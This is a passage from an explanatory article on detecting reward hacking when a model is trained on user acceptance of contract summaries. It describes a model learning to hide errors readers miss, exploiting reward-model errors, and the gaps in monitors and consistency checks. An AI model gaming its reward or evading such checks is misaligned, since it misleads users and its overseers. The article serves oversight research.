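The method depends on three assumptions. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must capture the treatment's whole effect on the later outcome, which is Prentice's criterion. The link between the early measures and the outcome must be the same in the older records as in the experiment. Training on acceptance threatens the last two, because a model that learns to hide errors changes what an acceptance means. The company also cannot test Prentice's criterion if its records of later outcomes come only from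 the old model.

Where the assumptions hold, the method can save years. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three others. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they came close to the programme's effects over nine years. But nobody was repeatedly adjusting the programme to improve those early figures, as a company does when it trains on acceptance.

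*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with the revenue a company actually earned over 18 months. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. But choosing a policy to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing. An early measure can therefore be useful for predicting an outcome and still be a poor thing to maximise.

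### How a good surrogate can point the wrong way

The contract example is a case of the *surrogate paradox*. Under either model, firms that file a summary have fewer disputes than firms that don't. The new model leads more firms to file, but disputes still increase because outcomes get worse for both groups.

Patients have died because of this paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved after it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

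VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, analysed how such reversals happen. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions he proposed for judging the risk, and each has a counterpart for contract summaries:

- **Does the treatment affect the outcome without going through the surrogate?** The new model might leave out clauses that readers don't miss, which causes disputes without making readers less likely to file.
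- **Does something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together?** Simple contracts may be both easier to summarise and less likely to cause disputes.
- **Does the treatment change the surrogate for the wrong people?** Filing may be a good sign only from owners who have read the contract, while the new model mainly persuades owners who haven't.

The first is the most worrying for a model trained on acceptance, because training rewards errors that readers overlook.

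### How often early results reverse

Reversals appear to be uncommon in ordinary product experiments. Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the one at two months 95% of the time. The experts also thought published work exaggerates the problem, because reversals make better stories.

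They did identify exceptions, including changes to how a platform judges the quality of content.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped using some quality measures, such as one against clickbait, for a group of users | More activity after one month, with views of content up about 0.4% | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdback group after three months |
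| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

Clickbait resembles the polished summary because users react well to both before knowing what is in them. The exceptions may therefore be more relevant to acceptance signals than the average. The Netflix figure also comes from comparing short-term and longer-term results in product experiments, whereas a contract company wants to know whether acceptance reflects correctness. Facebook and YouTube users eventually changed their behaviour because they could at least discover that the content was disappointing.

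One expert at the workshop described how optimisation can break a surrogate that previously worked. Suppose past experiments show that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7 without making the product more useful.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments are valuable for checking a surrogate. They also warn that a surrogate may work only for the kind of change it has been tested on. The contract company would therefore need to repeat the check from time to time as it keeps training its model.

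### Varying the weight on user feedback

A holdback shows the effect of everything that changed between two versions. To isolate user feedback, a developer can train several versions that differ only in how much weight the feedback has in the reward. Drug trials use the same logic when they compare several doses. These figures are invented:

| Weight on acceptance | Summaries accepted | Good summaries, according to a lawyer |
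|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 65% |

The warning sign is that, past some weight on user feedback, acceptance keeps rising while quality falls. Here that happens somewhere above 0.1. A company needs to test several weights because a little user feedback may help even if a lot does harm. If it tried only 0 and 0.2, it would see both acceptance and quality improve and could miss the better setting in between.

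Meta's experiment with hearts was a sweep of this kind. Such a sweep is expensive, since Han and colleagues trained each version for one to two days on 256 high-end graphics processors. A developer would also have to repeat it after changing other parts of the training.

Without an independent measure of quality, the sweep can show only that putting more weight on acceptance produces more acceptance. It can still help explain a change in style, such as more frequent farewells. User feedback is probably encouraging the farewells if they become more common with each increase in weight, but the cause is probably something else if they rise equally at every weight.

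### Counting what the model does

A company can track simple counts without judging the quality of any output. Cursor noticed from a falling editing rate that Composer was asking too many clarifying questions, and Meta could count responses containing "bye". A company whose model summarizes contracts could track the length of summaries, the number of page references and the share of summaries that mention automatic renewal. If that share falls from 30% to 12% while the contracts stay much the same, the company has reason to investigate. Individual readers couldn't notice the drop because each sees only their own summary.

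A sharp, unintended change in the counts is a warning sign, but it isn't always bad, so someone has to read examples before changing the reward. Counts also miss any behaviour that nobody thought to count, and a summary that gives the wrong renewal deadline would still pass a check for whether it mentions renewal.

Han and colleagues measured positive tone with a program and also read responses themselves. They consider this approach hard to scale and too crude to detect subtle changes. They add that user feedback makes the problem harder because users rather than researchers decide what gets rewarded.

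Language models could read far more output than people can. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests six models from five families as detectors of reward hacking, partly to see whether a detector that works on one source of examples also works on others. That matters for continual training because an updated model may learn a hack that the detector wasn't tested on.

### Disagreement between reward models

If a developer trains several reward models on different random samples of the same feedback, the models should give similar scores to familiar outputs, but their scores are more likely to differ for outputs unlike any in the feedback, where each model has to extrapolate.

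Suppose five reward models predict the probability that readers will file a summary. Their predictions range from 0.80 to 0.84 for an ordinary 400-word summary, but from 0.55 to 0.97 for a 60-word one. If the assistant is training against the model that predicts 0.97, the high score may be an error specific to that model. The warning sign is a spread that widens from one version of the assistant to the next, or a rise in the score used for training without a similar rise in the other models' scores.

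This can catch cases where the assistant exploits one reward model's errors, but not cases where all five models correctly predict the readers' judgements but the readers misjudge the summary. Reward models trained on different people's judgements are more informative. In Meta's experiment, scores from the reward model trained on experts' comparisons fell as predicted hearts rose.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for exploits in the reward model's internal activity instead. One model, the Hacker, learns to find outputs that exploit a fixed reward model, and another, the Auditor, learns to recognise those outputs from that activity. During later training, the Auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses. An Auditor trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress exploits in others, so it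 may not need an example of every hack in advance. But the Auditor learns from the reward model's failures, so it may miss a bad summary when the reward model correctly predicts that readers will accept it.

### Distance from the starting model

A developer can always calculate how far the model has moved from its starting point, for example as KL divergence, because the calculation needs no feedback. A sudden jump in this distance is a reason to look more closely, and so is a long stretch in which the distance keeps growing but acceptance hardly rises.

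But distance measures how much the model's behaviour has changed, not whether it has improved. The model could change by the same amount whether it learned to include every renewal clause or to omit them. An obvious hack can also produce only a small distance. The increase in farewells in Meta's aggressive version could occur with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 from the version trained without hearts, whereas choosing the best of four responses produces a divergence of about 0.6.

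### Contradictions that need no answer key

When two outputs contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this to find errors in tasks where the right answer is hard to determine. The developer chooses a rule that related answers must obey, then searches for cases that break it.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. For each suspect, they created ten variants that differed only in having a clearly better or worse criminal record. People may disagree about who deserves bail, but a worse record shouldn't help. For 78 of the suspects (5%), the model refused bail to the original and granted it to a variant with a worse record.

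A contract company could ask its assistant to summarise an agreement and then ask separately whether the agreement renews automatically. If the assistant answers yes but the summary doesn't mention renewal, either the answer is wrong or the summary omits an important clause. The company could run this check on the same 1,000 contracts after every update. An increase in both mismatches and acceptance would be a warning sign.

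The checks miss consistent errors. If the assistant overlooks the clause both times, its answers agree. Fluri and colleagues stress that passing such checks does not prove a model is reliable.

Training a model to pass one check may not help with others either. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between such pairs fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The researchers treat this as only a small piece of evidence, and it comes from a 2023 model, but it is another reason to keep some checks out of training.

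### Why some information must come from elsewhere

Suppose readers react to a summary with a hidden error just as they would to a correct one. They keep it, come back to the service and give it the same number of stars. The company then can't use those reactions to tell the two summaries apart, however many it collects and however it combines them.

The methods that can find such an error all use something the reader didn't have at the time. A lawyer reads the contract, a holdback group reveals disputes two years later, and a count across thousands of summaries shows that they mention renewal clauses less often than before. An AI judge that sees only the summary is in the same position as the small firm's owner, but one that also gets the 40-page agreement can look for the clause on page 31.
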